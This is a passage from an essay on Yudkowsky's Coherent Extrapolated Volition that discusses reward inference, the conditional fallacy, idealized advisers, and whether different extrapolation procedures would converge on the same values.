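| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Opens cages, sees friends |
| Indifferent | Takes these actions whatever the rewards are | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Opens cages, sees friends |

An AI trying to help Fred would open more cages if it believed the first row, shut them if it believed the second, and do neither if it believed the third. Watching him for longer wouldn't help it choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so it predicts every action perfectly and has nothing left to learn from behaviour. They also show that for any reward function, not just the ones in these rows, some planner would turn it into Fred's actual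 behaviour.

The first row's planner is fully rational, so it never makes mistakes. Most of us would pick that row, which seems harmless because Fred's choices look sensible. But for the Fred who drinks bleach because he thinks it is water, it implies that he wanted bleach. To describe him properly, we need a planner that makes his mistakes, paired with a reward function for what he was really after.

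### Why simplicity doesn't help

The AI might fall back on Occam's razor, the preference for simple theories, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it favours the wrong answers here. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Suppose that the shortest program for Fred's policy is a million bits long. Applying the planner in a matching pair to its reward function gives the policy, so no matching pair can be much shorter than a million bits. Each pair in the table needs only the policy and a few extra instructions, such as "give 1 to whatever Fred does and 0 to everything else", which take, say, 100 bits. A pair that fits our ordinary judgements about Fred also has to specify which of his actions are mistakes and how serious they are, which might take 10,000 bits. In a standard version of Occam's razor, each extra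 bit halves an explanation's initial probability. The sensible pair would then start out 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times less likely than any pair in the table, and since they all predict the same behaviour, no evidence about behaviour could change that ratio.

Simplicity also can't distinguish the sensible pair from its opposite. We could reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner first reverse them back. Fred's behaviour would stay the same and the program would be only slightly longer, but he would now count as wanting to avoid everything he wanted before.

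Armstrong and Mindermann prove that pairs like those in the table are among the simplest, provided the programming language has short expressions for basic steps like reversing a sign. They argue, but don't prove, that sensible pairs are longer. One of their reasons is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible account of those people would have to include how far off each price was. Somebody might still find a short theory that generates all these details, but Armstrong and Mindermann take the long history of failed attempts as evidence that nobody will.

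### Hidden facts and judgements about mistakes

To get any further, an AI needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, that nobody could deduce from observation alone. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so presumably they share some assumptions of this sort. Armstrong and Mindermann see the result as an instance of Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

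Some of what is missing may be ordinary fact that behaviour doesn't reveal, so "normative" may be too strong a word for it. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, although he has been betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites, but her action is the same. If we could see that her brain was calculating the odds from the cards and that she called because they were good, we would conclude that she wanted the money.

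CEV has this advantage, since Yudkowsky's procedure starts from a readout of Fred's brain. The theorem is about behaviour, so it doesn't show that a perfect predictor of minds couldn't identify a volition. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that looking inside Alice helps only if we know what the parts of her brain represent, and neurons aren't labelled. But working that out sounds like a very hard neuroscience problem, and someone who thinks extrapolation is prediction can reasonably expect a perfect predictor to solve it.

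A brain readout seems less able to settle which of Fred's choices are mistakes. In the Allais paradox, many people choose between gambles in a way that breaks a standard rule of rational choice. The psychologists Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. A complete readout would show how Fred weighs the gambles, but not whether the AI should respect that pattern as something he cares about or remove it as an error.

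The same difficulty affects the bliss machine from the previous section. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that changes somebody's behaviour by drugs, propaganda or brain surgery. We could describe the person as rational throughout, with a reward function that favours one thing before the intervention and another afterwards. Or we could say that what he wants never changed, and that the intervention forced him to act against it. Both descriptions predict everything he does. Nearly everyone would choose the second description for coercive surgery, though many of us would choose the first for falling in love. Both descriptions also fit the woman who comes out of the bliss machine wanting only pleasure.

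Researchers can still make progress by starting from modest assumptions. A common one is that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they choose better options more often, but not always. In the usual model, the odds of choosing one option over another are *e* raised to the power of the difference between their rewards. Suppose that Fred means to study every evening but watches television on 70 evenings out of 100. The AI would infer that television is worth more to him than studying by

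ln(70 / 30) ≈ 0.85,

and more evenings would only make it more confident. It would never suspect that he keeps giving in to the same temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe as promising a method in which an AI starts with a noisily rational planner and then adapts it to fit systematic errors. This may work well for people whose errors are small, but the AI has to take it from its programmers that people are close to rational.

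### Wanting, advising and voting

The AI could look at what the extrapolated Fred wants instead of working backwards from actions. It would then need to know whether that means what he wants for himself or for the present Fred. *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational* (Johnson 1997) defends an "example model", on which we have reason to do whatever we would be motivated to do if we were rational. The philosopher Michael Smith prefers an "advice model", on which we have reason to do whatever our rational selves would advise. Railton's account of a person's good resembles Smith's model because it depends on what the informed self would want the actual person to want. An extrapolated self could also vote on what the AI should do for everyone.

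These rules can give three different answers in the same case. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, discusses an example of Sobel's about a food that people are glad to have tasted once but never want to taste again. Suppose Fred hasn't tried it, but his extrapolated self and most of the other guests at tonight's dinner have.

| Reading rule | Question for the extrapolated Fred | Answer |
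|---|---|---|
| What he wants for himself | Would you like some? | No |
| What he advises | Should the present Fred try some? | Yes, once |
| What he votes for | Should the kitchen serve it to everybody? | No, because most of the guests have had it |

A vote also depends on what the voter expects to happen next. Arbital describes a safeguard in which the AI extrapolates everyone on Earth, then lets the extrapolated selves of the people who contributed to the project accept or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people that would use power without any concern for others. Suppose Grace, a contributor, rates the first result at 60 and the second at 80, and considers anything above 50 tolerable. If she votes strategically, she will reject the first result to get the second. The vote is meant to test only whether the first result is too horrible to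 allow, so the procedure deletes strategic considerations from the extrapolation. Grace then accepts the first result, although her wants are the same.

Advice has its own complications. Shemmer finds four ways to interpret Railton's phrase about what my informed self "would want me to want", and argues that three are inadequate. The informed self can't sensibly want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me. So we have to specify how I could rationally acquire the desire, which limits the advice to what the informed self could reliably convey to me. Galaxy Joe might be unable to recommend his patterns of light, however good they were, because he couldn't give Carlsmith a reason that Carlsmith would understand.

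An AI wouldn't always need to persuade anybody, just as someone who brings a friend lemonade when there is no orange juice doesn't first have to make the friend want lemonade. The programmers could therefore replace "what he would want me to want" with "what he would want done for me", and Shemmer's limit might disappear. But the limit also protected Carlsmith from having his world filled with light on the authority of someone he couldn't understand. Without it, the AI could act on wishes at a greater distance, in Yudkowsky's sense.

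### The conditional fallacy

There is a general reason not to use what the extrapolated self wants for itself. In *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, Shope (1978) named a mistake he found in theories of knowledge and ethics, including John Rawls's definition of "good". Roughly, a philosopher explains something about the actual person by what would be true if that person were different, and overlooks that the difference would remove the thing being explained.

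Muehlhauser and crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to go to the cinema and needs to look up when the film starts. A fully informed version of this person already knows the time, so has no desire to look it up. If we inferred what is good for the person from what the informed version wants, we would conclude that checking the time does them no good, although they need to do it.

Any of CEV's conditions could have this effect. A much faster mind might never need a rest after an hour of arithmetic, but Fred does. If his hatred of Steve had faded, he wouldn't want help controlling his temper, though the actual Fred could use some. In each case, the AI would have correctly predicted the wants of someone who no longer has Fred's problem.

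The advice model was meant to avoid this. An adviser who knows when the film starts can still recommend that Fred look it up, or just tell him. Robertson adds that an adviser may not need to be fully informed. Knowing that Fred is ignorant about something might be enough to see that he should go to the library, even if the adviser is ignorant about it too.

But some adviser models bring the problem back. *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* (Hyun, 2015) criticises Kate Manne's theory that a person has a reason to do something only if an ideal conversation with an adviser would leave them at least somewhat motivated to do it. Hyun imagines Ms. Introvert, who gets lonely if she goes too long without conversation but needs weeks to recover from each one. She hasn't spoken to anyone for a long time, and an old friend is in town, so she clearly has a reason to call. But discussing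 it with the ideal adviser would exhaust her need for company, and she would then have no motivation to call.

Manne replies to such worries that we can choose a shorter conversation. Someone about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin, would lose interest in finding out what was in the glass once an adviser had told him. But if the adviser said only that it wasn't what he thought, he would want to find out. Hyun accepts that this works for the petrol case, but says it fails for Ms. Introvert because even the shortest conversation exhausts her.

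CEV's condition that people grow up together could affect her even more. The AI might predict a Ms. Introvert who has spent fifty years in company and longs to be left alone. If it followed what the predicted Ms. Introvert wanted for herself, it would discourage the friend from visiting. Railton's version does better, because the predicted Ms. Introvert can remember what loneliness was like and recommend the call without anyone having to consult the real one.

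Philosophers disagree about whether advice of this kind still expresses the person's own point of view. Johnson argues that a theory that bases a person's reasons on advice no longer ties those reasons to what would motivate the person if rational, which was the purpose of such theories. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, replies that the adviser's recommendations depend so heavily on the actual person's psychology that they must be that person's reasons. This reply is persuasive when the adviser wants the same things as Fred and only knows more about how to get them. It is less persuasive when the conditions have changed what the adviser cares about, as CEV's conditions are supposed to be able to do.

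### An adviser who recommends death

Reading Fred's volition off his informed self could go badly. Sobel worries that this self might think Fred better off dead because it is comparing Fred's life with its own instead of judging how good Fred's life is. But Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that death may sometimes be good for a person, so the programmers can't simply delete every such recommendation.

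Suppose that a life no better than not existing is worth 0, Fred's life is worth 50, and the adviser's is worth 1,000. Fred's life is a gain of 50 over not existing, so he has every reason to keep living, but it is a loss of 950 from what the adviser is used to. The fallacy occurs here too. Fred may be content partly because he has never known anything better, and the extrapolation removes that ignorance.

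One reply is that the adviser would lack the human reaction to losses, as Yudkowsky expects, and so would count 50 as 50 whatever it was used to. The AI would also give it an accurate model of the original Fred, who would feel even modest improvements in his life as joyful gains. Another commenter thinks the adviser would obviously recommend raising Fred to its own level, since whoever created the adviser already knows how. That assumes Fred would accept, but he may not want to become the adviser. A reader of Arbital's article suggests giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills that Fred could gain himself with enough time and resources. Such an adviser would see him as misinformed rather than hopeless, but Arbital's version of CEV requires it to think as fast as the AI, which it couldn't do.

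Any of these might work, but none of them corrects a prediction error. Yudkowsky's repair also changes what the AI is doing. He would usually call the whole process extrapolation, but says that the word, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 define it, sounds like surgery on a mind followed by prediction. He has in mind the more general instruction to "look over this accurate human decision model and do X with it", and somebody has to specify X. One commenter objects that Sobel treats the adviser too much like a human being who could go mad or despair. If the AI removes those human reactions, it can avoid recommending death, but its output is no longer a prediction of what any version of Fred would say.

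### Asking for a verdict

The AI might avoid all this by forecasting the extrapolated Fred's answer to a question such as "Should I open the cages?" It would take that answer as his volition, instead of inferring his volition from his actions.

Answering a question is also an action, so Fred's answers are already part of his policy. In the table of planners, the anti-rational Fred would say "yes" because he wanted the cages shut. To rule him out, the AI has to assume that people's considered answers are usually a good guide to what they want. This assumption is very reasonable and much easier to write down than a catalogue of every human bias, but people's answers can be unreliable even when they are honest. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which question order changed what people reported about their own values.

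The programmers could also define the volition as the answer, much as Christiano's definition takes the final number. Then the AI wouldn't have to infer the volition from the answer, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem wouldn't apply. But someone could instead define the volition as the opposite of the answer, and the AI would predict the opposite just as well. We prefer the first definition because we think people's answers deserve respect.

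Asking for a verdict helps with the conditional fallacy, as long as the extrapolated self understands the present one and still cares about it. It doesn't help with an adviser who understands Fred perfectly and sincerely thinks he would be better off dead.

The AI also has to choose which question to ask. Rosati notes that not everything a fully informed person would want herself to want is part of her own good. Suppose Denny's extrapolated self recommends the piano when the AI asks what would be best for Denny, but the malaria charity when it asks what Denny should do with the $10,000. Both answers could be honest and well informed, so whether Denny gets the piano depends on which question is in the AI's instructions. Railton's account suggests the first question because it is about a person's good, while CEV suggests the second because it is meant to guide an AI that affects everyone.

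## Whether people's own wishes can choose the conditions

The programmers seem to have many decisions to make, including what Denny sees before he chooses between the piano and the malaria charity, whether the altruist reads the novel, and whose company Fred grows up in. A supporter of CEV can reply that Denny, the altruist and Fred should make these decisions themselves. What they would choose is a fact about them, and a good enough AI could predict it. If this reply works, the programmers don't have to choose the conditions, just as they don't have to choose whether Fred wants a banana.

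### How CEV applies to itself

Two clauses of the definition put this reply into practice. The first, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", concerns what goes into a person's volition. Yudkowsky wants the AI to work out first whether Fred wants a particular desire to count, and only then what kind of AI his volition favours. If Fred would want his hatred of Steve left out, the AI leaves it out before consulting him about anything else.

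The phrase "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" applies to the whole procedure. The programmers write an initial dynamic, which the AI uses to work out what procedure for extrapolating volitions people would prefer, and the AI can then replace the initial dynamic with that procedure. Yudkowsky makes the question more and more general, ending with a request for "a piece of code that humanity wants to run". That code might not extrapolate volitions at all. If people would prefer that nobody acted on their extrapolated volitions, the AI would replace itself with something else or shut down.

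For this reason he thinks the programmers needn't get the dynamic exactly right the first time. Suppose they give everyone a year to think, and people who had thought for a year would see that they needed ten. The successor dynamic would give them ten, so the programmers' bad guess would do no lasting harm.

In *Re: Collective Volition*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2004) says the AI should treat its decision process as an approximation to what extrapolated humankind would decide. He was replying to a correspondent who had described humanity's volition as data that the AI consults to find out what people want. An AI with the fixed goal of satisfying human desires might succeed by altering humans until their desires were easy to satisfy. One that approximates humanity's decisions would do this only if extrapolated people would decide on it. Yudkowsky also prefers "decide" to "want"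 because people have to make some choices about how to handle their wants, such as whether to look for the best outcome or accept one that is good enough. They could also make decisions about the AI's own code, so predicting their decisions would include predicting what they would do with it.

### What the programmers still have to supply

The AI can't predict which code Fred would prefer until it has some definition of "would prefer". Yudkowsky says that one "cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", meaning that the initial dynamic must be well-defined in an engineering sense and work well enough to answer extremely complex questions. He compares this to an AI that improves its own code. The AI may eventually rewrite every line, but somebody has to write a first version that is good enough to begin.

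He also distinguishes two ways a procedure might refer to itself. "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier", he writes, because nobody can become flongier until the word means something. But the AI can work out how Fred would define wisdom if he knew more and thought faster. It can then work out how a Fred who was wiser by that definition would define wisdom, and repeat this until the definition stops changing.

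For example, Fred might now think that wisdom is knowing many proverbs. A better-informed Fred might say that it is good judgement about people, and a Fred with better judgement about people might add some doubt about his own judgement. If another round made no difference, the AI would have a definition of wisdom that no programmer wrote. But the programmers would still have to define "knew more" and "thought faster", because the first round relies on those terms and no earlier round could define them.

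The initial dynamic also affects which replacements are possible. Yudkowsky first proposed rules that would give strong agreement more influence and settle disagreement through something like a political compromise. Later, while still writing the essay, he noticed that a rule requiring compromise would be almost impossible to remove, because people would have to compromise about removing it. He concluded that the initial dynamic shouldn't include steps that nobody can reverse.

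He gives a similar reason for starting with humanity as a whole rather than with a separate volition for each individual. People who each controlled only their own affairs couldn't redesign the rules for how they affect each other, or decide to become a collective. A collective could still decide to let everyone go their own way.

Starting wherever there are the most ways out is a sensible rule, but not a neutral one. An AI could help apply it by predicting which starts lead to which successors. A libertarian correspondent was uncomfortable that a majority could coerce people under CEV. Yudkowsky granted that if libertarianism is correct, it is wrong to design an initial dynamic that allows coercion. He still chose the collective start as a precaution, because he wasn't sure that libertarianism was correct. That choice is a reasonable response to moral uncertainty, but it isn't a prediction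 of what anyone would want.

Some early mistakes would also be hard to correct later. Yudkowsky guesses that the successor to the initial dynamic will contain a Bill of Rights, which might stay in force forever, even if people later changed their minds. The people who imposed it would be those the AI had extrapolated using the programmers' definition.

### Asking people as they are now

Carlsmith considers two ways of basing the conditions on a person's own attitudes. An AI could use the person's actual attitudes towards different ways of reflecting, or the attitudes an idealized version of the person would have.

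Using Fred's actual attitudes seems simpler. On this approach, the extrapolated Fred should be calm and give a lot of weight to simple principles because the actual Fred trusts people who reason like that. This fits the idea that Fred's values are up to him.

But Fred may be as divided about how to reflect as he is about what to want. Carlsmith compares relying on Fred's wishes here to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to "vote on it using the best procedure". If Fred's brain already contained a method for resolving such conflicts, even one he couldn't describe, the AI would only have to run it forward. Carlsmith doubts that most people have anything so definite. If Bob were asked to design a parliament of different versions of himself, his design might depend on the weather, what he had for breakfast, or the order in which he had read certain books. The AI could ask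 Bob which of these circumstances best represents him, but his answer might depend on the same sorts of things.

The AI could reasonably treat the effects of breakfast as noise. The effects of the books are harder to dismiss, because reading is one way people find out how they ought to think. A perfect predictor would know what Bob would design after every breakfast and every sequence of books, but it would still need to know which of these influences to average out and which to respect.

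Carlsmith also objects that using Fred's actual attitudes would make some of them infallible, because the AI would use them to evaluate everything else he wants without evaluating them. If Fred were happy to look at the whirling pixels, or wanted to fix his beliefs permanently before learning anything awkward, the AI would have to go along with it. Most of us would think he was making the kind of mistake that CEV should correct.

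People also don't usually treat their own methods of reasoning as infallible. Suppose a woman trusts a way of balancing principles against intuitions, and then learns that it would lead her to stop caring about animals. She might stop caring about them, or she might conclude that the method is flawed.

She already knows where her method leads, so a better forecast wouldn't remove her doubt. Carlsmith can imagine having the same doubt about a process of his own, even with full information.

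A defender of the predictive reading could reply that an AI could also predict whether she would eventually resolve her doubt by keeping the method or rejecting it. This is true, but the AI would first have to specify how long she took to decide, whom she talked to, and how she weighed what they said. If the outcome depended on these specifications, she could have the same doubt about them.

### Asking people as they would become

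The other way is to ask which procedure Fred would choose if he were idealized. This would allow for his present opinions about reflection being wrong, but we would first need to know how to idealize him. Answering "in whatever way he would choose if he were idealized" is circular, like saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select.

We might escape the circle by looking for a *self-endorsing procedure*, one that people would choose again after going through it. Carlsmith thinks this test is much too easy to pass. Whatever values a procedure leaves Fred with, he has a reason to approve of it, because it produces people who pursue those values. Thorough brainwashing would pass this test as easily as it passes the test of approval afterwards.

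Arbital mentions a rule that might pass the test perfectly, which is to decide what is right by whichever method would result in the most paperclips if people adopted it. If adopting this rule led to the most paperclips, the rule would select itself. Arbital dismisses it because even people who are very confused about what is right can tell that this isn't it. The dismissal is surely correct, but it relies on what we think about paperclips now, before any idealization. So the AI would again be using people's actual attitudes, at least to decide which self-endorsing procedures to take seriously.

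Carlsmith looks for a compromise in which better-informed versions of a person check each step that the others take. Ten copies of him could think for a thousand years, for instance, taking each step only if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about it for a thousand years. But he can't see why there should be ten copies and not a hundred, or why nobody should check the checkers. If the original process had 100 steps, and every check also had 100 steps that needed checking, there would be 100 checks at the first level, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third. The checks would never be complete, so nobody could take the first step.

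Engineers face a similar regress and aren't troubled by it. If a process has a 10% chance of containing a mistake, and each level of checking catches nine mistakes out of ten, the chance falls to 1% after one level and 0.1% after two. They can stop there because another level would hardly matter.

This is a good reply for factual questions, where a step is right or wrong before anyone checks it. But Carlsmith is discussing a view on which the outcome of the process makes something valuable for him. On that view, a step can be mistaken only relative to the process that counts, so the engineers' 10% has no meaning until somebody specifies that process.

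Idealized people might also return the question unanswered. Carlsmith imagines someone who thinks he should do whatever he would do with full information. When he gets full information and asks himself what to do, he can only repeat that rule. Yudkowsky had a similar worry in 2004. He thought people should invent their own philosophies rather than ask their extrapolated volitions, because they might one day ask and be told, "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition."

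Suppose Fred's only opinion about the chimpanzees' cages is that the AI should do whatever it predicts he would say on reflection. If *x* is what he would say, the AI has to solve

*x* = *x*,

and both "open them" and "leave them shut" are solutions. The AI wouldn't have made a mistake in predicting Fred. There would be nothing to predict until Fred, at some stage of the extrapolation, made up his mind in a way that wasn't a guess about how he would make up his mind. Yudkowsky's remedy is for the AI to help people without arguing with them or showing them its reasoning, which should make such deference less common.

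### Three procedures and their graduates

A small model shows how far prediction can take this approach. Let *f* be the function that takes each procedure for reflection to the procedure that people would choose after going through it. Suppose there are only three procedures. (The last one's label has nothing to do with the *C* that stands for idealizing conditions.)

- **Procedure A:** Fred thinks alone, and can refuse in advance to consider anything that would change his deepest commitments.
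- **Procedure B:** Fred thinks alone, but has to hear every argument.
- **Procedure C:** Fred hears every argument and discusses them all with other people.

After procedure A, Fred still has his deepest commitments and is glad he could protect them, so he would choose A again. After procedure B, he has changed his mind about many things and wishes someone had been there to point out his mistakes, so he would choose C. After procedure C, he is grateful for the company and would choose C again. In symbols, *f*(A) = A, *f*(B) = C and *f*(C) = C.

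| The programmers start with | Fred then chooses | That Fred then chooses | Where the process ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A |
| B | C | C | C |
| C | C | C | C |

A perfect predictor could fill in this table, which would be useful. If the programmers started with B, the people B produces would consider that a mistake, and the AI would correct it without further help. Yudkowsky hopes the initial dynamic will work this way.

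But A and C each lead Fred to endorse the procedure he used. On reflection, he would choose A if he reflects by A, and C if he reflects by either of the others. His choice therefore depends on which procedure he starts with, and the table doesn't specify that.

The AI might count the rows and notice that two of the three lead to C. But the programmers could have listed two versions of A, one allowing Fred ten years to think and the other eleven. If each version endorsed itself, two rows would lead to a version of A and two to C.

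The AI might instead let the Fred who went through A and the Fred who went through C discuss the matter. The first Fred knows that the discussion could change his commitments, and would rather not take part. Making him take part would be very like using procedure C, while letting him refuse would be very like using procedure A.

The best hope for letting people's wishes choose the conditions is to rely on what Fred wants today. If he would clearly pick procedure B, the AI could start there, move on to C, and ignore A. This would work for anyone with a stable opinion about how to reflect, and it would leave the programmers much less to decide. But Fred may have no stable opinion today, or he may have one that we would regard as a mistake. If he would pick A because he is afraid of being wrong, it isn't obvious whether respecting his wishes means using A or helping him get over his fear.

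Not every version of *f* has this problem. Each of the three procedures could lead to any of the three, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible versions. In nine of them, every start leads to the same self-endorsing procedure, so the programmers' choice doesn't affect where the process ends. In eight others, no procedure is self-endorsing, so the process never settles. For example, if *f*(A) = B, *f*(B) = C and *f*(C) = A, Fred would keep cycling through the three procedures.

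These numbers don't measure how likely real people are to agree, because people's minds don't pick a version of *f* at random. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a forum comment, defends the hope for a "path-independent attractor-well", which would make it unimportant who builds the AI, after a reader called the idea "literally false". In this model, that would mean hoping that the real *f* is like one of the nine.

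Self-endorsement has a close parallel in the theory of voting. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson study societies that choose the voting rule for their future decisions, where each rule sets the number of votes needed to change the status quo. They call a rule self-stable if, in a vote held under that rule, no other rule would get enough votes to replace it.

Suppose 100 people have to choose between requiring 51 votes for any change and requiring 67. Sixty prefer the 51-vote rule, and forty prefer the 67-vote rule. If they already use the 51-vote rule, it survives because only forty people want to change it. If they already use the 67-vote rule, it also survives, because only sixty people want to change it. The people have the same wishes in both cases. Concluding that they really want the 51-vote rule because sixty of them prefer it would already be applying the 51-vote rule.

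Barberà and Jackson also find situations in which no self-stable rule exists. A later version of *Choosing How to Choose* lets a society have one rule for ordinary business and another for amending its constitution, and proves that a self-stable constitution then always exists, though more than one might be self-stable. Fred's wishes, unlike those of the voters in the example, depend on the procedure he goes through, so the people a procedure produces should be even more likely to approve of it.

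### Learning what the programmers mean

Another way to replace the programmers' choice with a prediction is to tell the AI to imagine people "knowing more" without defining the phrase, and let it predict what the programmers mean.

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks AIs by how well they can do this. If told to cure someone's cancer, an AI at the lowest level might propose a plan that removes the cancer but kills the patient, and its users would have to veto the plan. An AI at the level called "Do What I Know I Mean" has a psychological model that predicts how its users behave, and can guess that they want the patient to be healthier. An AI at the next level can notice when learning something more would change a user's mind. Extrapolated volition comes above that. In Arbital's article on CEV, the first CEV system would run on top of a "Do What I Know I Mean" system, at least until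 the AI rewrote itself.

What a speaker means is largely a factual question. An AI could learn that a programmer's idea of "knowing more" includes seeing a table of malaria deaths but not strangers' phone numbers or a hypnotic spiral. It could also check its predictions about new cases by asking her, which it can't do with predictions about the extrapolated Fred. Learning what she means would rule out the potted plant and many less absurd misunderstandings. The programmers also wouldn't have to write a formal definition of every term, which they might well get wrong.

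However, the programmers may not have decided what they mean in hard cases. Suppose the AI predicts how ten of them would answer if asked whether "knowing more" includes reading the novel that turns altruists into egoists. Six would say yes, three would say no, and one would not know. A correct prediction would show how these people use the phrase, but not whether the altruist should read the novel.

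The AI could predict what people would agree on after a week of discussion, but this goes beyond what they know they mean, and the AI would need to specify who speaks first, what they read and how they settle disagreements. When an AI predicts what people would want if they knew more, Arbital recommends that it warn its users and not act on its own, unless they trust its model a great deal. This seems wise, but it also means that the programmers have to decide about the novel.

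Even when everyone agrees on what a condition means, we may not want the AI to use that meaning. Suppose the Ancient Greeks in Arbital's example program an AI to imagine people who "consider more arguments", and they all assume that nothing a slave says can count as an argument. An AI that understood them perfectly would extrapolate Greeks who never had to answer a slave's objections to slavery. We would want it to use a better idea of what an argument is, perhaps the one the Greeks would have accepted after further thought. But then the AI has to extrapolate their use of the word first, and someone has to specify how it should do that.

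Arbital's account of extrapolated volition has a similar gap. It uses conditions "that we would endorse" to separate valid arguments from those that merely change our minds. If this means the conditions we would endorse now, the Greeks' conditions would leave out the slaves. If it means the ones we would endorse after hearing more arguments, the AI needs to know which arguments to include before it can find out what those conditions are.

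### Is a satisfactory start enough?

Yudkowsky acknowledges that when programmers hand decisions to humanity, that "is still a decision", and that different satisfactory definitions of volition may lead to different self-consistent ends. He suggests that the AI could survey the possible starts and ends and predict what "humane philosophers" would think of them, to see whether one was obviously best. If several remained, each best by its own standard, his response is "okay. Whatever", as long as people end up somewhere good to live.

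He points out that many small things could affect the distant future as much as the programmers do, such as a bird chirping at their window or a few lines in a webcomic. If people wanted to fight over the random numbers in the AI's program, he says he would roll thirteen dice to set them, then auction the dice on eBay. He argues that human history has always depended on accidents, so it would be unreasonable to reject CEV because its outcome depends on some too.

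This is a good defence of CEV as a plan. Carlsmith's regress is a problem for anyone who wants a process whose result *defines* what is valuable. He says he isn't objecting to the search for a process we would be happy to trust over our present selves, and programmers need only a process they can trust in that way. Similarly, someone lost on a mountain who finds two paths, each leading to a safe village, can take either one without first proving that one of the villages is the correct destination.

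The comparison with the bird is less convincing, because better forecasting makes the choice of a start less like an accident. The bird doesn't know what its song will lead to. Programmers who don't know where A and C lead are in a similar position, and we could call the result an accident. But once an AI has shown them that A would preserve Fred's deepest commitments and C would change them, starting with A is a decision about his commitments.

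Yudkowsky worries that programmers would look at the results and pick a definition that suits them. He would allow them at least three tries, which he describes as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58), but he would be extremely reluctant to allow sixteen, which would be 4 bits. If the AI searches for a definition that gives a coherent answer, he wants it to vary only how far it extrapolates people and which of two orders of evaluation it uses. He also wants it to accept the first adequate result instead of looking for the best one. Arbital adds that if a project needed a dozen tries, the definition that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

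These are sensible precautions against cheating, but they restrict how the programmers use forecasts, so they have to come from something other than the forecasts. They also assume that the programmers start with a few plausible definitions and can recognize an adequate result.

Yudkowsky offers programmers a test for whether a start is satisfactory. He asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly didn't want to ruin the future, and says that he follows that advice himself. In his story, the al-Qaeda programmers ask what they would tell an atheist American Jew in the same position. One suggests telling him to study the Qur'an, but another points out that he would never listen. They need advice that could help someone escape from very deep mistakes, and that he would want them to follow too. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him not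 to trust his present self, but to imagine a version of himself who knew more, had thought faster and had grown up further with humanity, and to include everyone else in the extrapolation.

The test gives the programmers a reason to prefer procedure C to procedure A, since few people would advise an opponent to protect his deepest commitments from every argument against them. It doesn't require them to predict where either procedure would lead. But it relies on fairness between people who disagree, so it would give no reason to someone who didn't care about being fair. Yudkowsky seems to accept this, since he calls implementing CEV "just my attempt not to be a jerk". After procedure A, Fred might reply that it isn't kind to argue people out of what they care about most. The AI could have predicted that reply, but the programmers would have to decide whether he was right.

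## Whether different conditions would give the same answer

If procedures A and C left Fred wanting the same things, the programmers could start with either. If the table of deaths and the malaria ward both led Denny to donate, it wouldn't matter which he saw. A supporter of the predictive reading can therefore accept that the programmers have to choose a specification, but hope that the choice makes no difference. If it makes none, extrapolation would be almost entirely a prediction task. An AI could check whether the choice matters by forecasting the output of many specifications and comparing them.

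### Four specifications and three questions

Suppose an AI predicts what share of humanity would support each of three proposals under four specifications. These invented figures show what it might find:

| Specification | Prevent human extinction | Open the chimpanzees' cages | Free everyone from having to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learn facts from tables and think alone | 97% | 55% | 70% |
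| People learn from vivid experience and think alone | 99% | 85% | 62% |
| People think alone and give simple principles a lot of weight | 93% | 91% | 35% |
| People grow up together for fifty years | 98% | 72% | 48% |

If the AI acts on any proposal that more than half of people would support, it will prevent extinction and open the cages whichever specification the programmers choose. Their choice affects only whether it acts on the proposal about work.

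The choice of specification matters when it moves support across the point at which the AI would act differently. The size of the differences doesn't show whether this happens. Support for opening the cages varies by 36 percentage points and support for ending work by 35, but only the decision about work depends on the specification. If the AI needed a two-thirds majority, the decision about the cages would depend on it too, because 55% would not be enough.

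The AI could also tell the programmers which of their disagreements matter. For the proposal about work, they could stop arguing about tables and vivid experience, since a majority would support it either way. They would still have to discuss how much weight to give simple principles and whether people should grow up together.

### Why the answers might agree

Yudkowsky says the AI wouldn't force people's wishes to cohere. He expects many disagreements to shrink anyway. Some rest on different guesses about facts, and these should fade as people know more. Others come from poor solutions to problems, which people would improve by thinking faster, or from impulses that would matter less to the people they wish they were.

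He also argues that love adds up across people but hatred doesn't. Two groups that hate each other want opposite things, so their wishes cancel, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other.

A simple calculation shows how this could make the choice of specification matter less. Suppose there are two groups of 50 people. Everyone wants to help their own group, which counts as +1 for that group. A share *h* of each group wants to harm the other group, which counts as −1, and the rest want to help it. The total for each group is then

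50 + 50(1 − *h*) − 50*h* = 100 − 100*h*.

This is positive unless everyone hates the other group. One specification might reduce hatred greatly and another only slightly, but the AI would help both groups in either case.

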